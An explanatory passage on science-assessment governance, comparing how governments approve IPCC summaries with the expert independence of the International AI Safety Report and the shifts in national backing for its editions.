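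In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the Summary for Policymakers on ways of reducing emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, suggested in an open letter to the organisers that "Summary by Policymakers" would be a better name. He complained that the only way to get the section on that subject approved had been to remove whatever made any government uncomfortable, which meant deleting almost 75% of the text.

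Delegates at the same meeting also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Several of the report's authors discussed the episode in the journal *Science* that July. Some governments had worried that such groupings would influence the coming climate treaty and their duties under it. The AI declarations show the same caution about implied obligations. The deleted material stayed in the full report but lost prominence and official approval.

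The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, gives the independent experts who write it full discretion over its content. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts. The report assesses evidence and makes no policy recommendations, which removes one common reason for governments to interfere. The UK announced it at Bletchley as a "State of the Science" report, according to a minister's statement to the UK Parliament. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK's AI institute provides the secretariat.

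Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated panel members for the January 2025 edition, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. A country can nominate a member without endorsing every finding, so this backing is looser than IPCC approval. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the UK and the EU, supported the February 2026 edition. TIME reported that month that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back it.

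A report's independence may weaken political commitment to it, because ministers can more easily dispute or ignore a text they did not approve. The leaders at Seoul said they intended to use such assessments to guide their policies "where appropriate", and the ministers "note" the interim edition. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text mentions the report.

The IPCC's experience makes this argument less convincing. Governments approved its summary on 1.5°C of warming line by line in October 2018. At the UN climate conference in Katowice that December, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait still refused to "welcome" the report and wanted only to "note" it.

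The writers' independence also cannot explain why the United States withdrew its support from the AI report, since they were just as independent in 2025, when it took part. Its 2025 nominee was chosen under the previous administration. In January 2026, the month before TIME's report, President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the IPCC, even though the United States could bargain over every line of that body's summaries.

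Independence has a smaller drawback. When a government has approved an IPCC sentence, other governments can quote it in negotiations as common ground, but the AI report has no such agreed sentences. Its independence did allow it to describe loss of control and biological weapons in the same weeks that diplomats in Paris and New Delhi left them out of their declarations.
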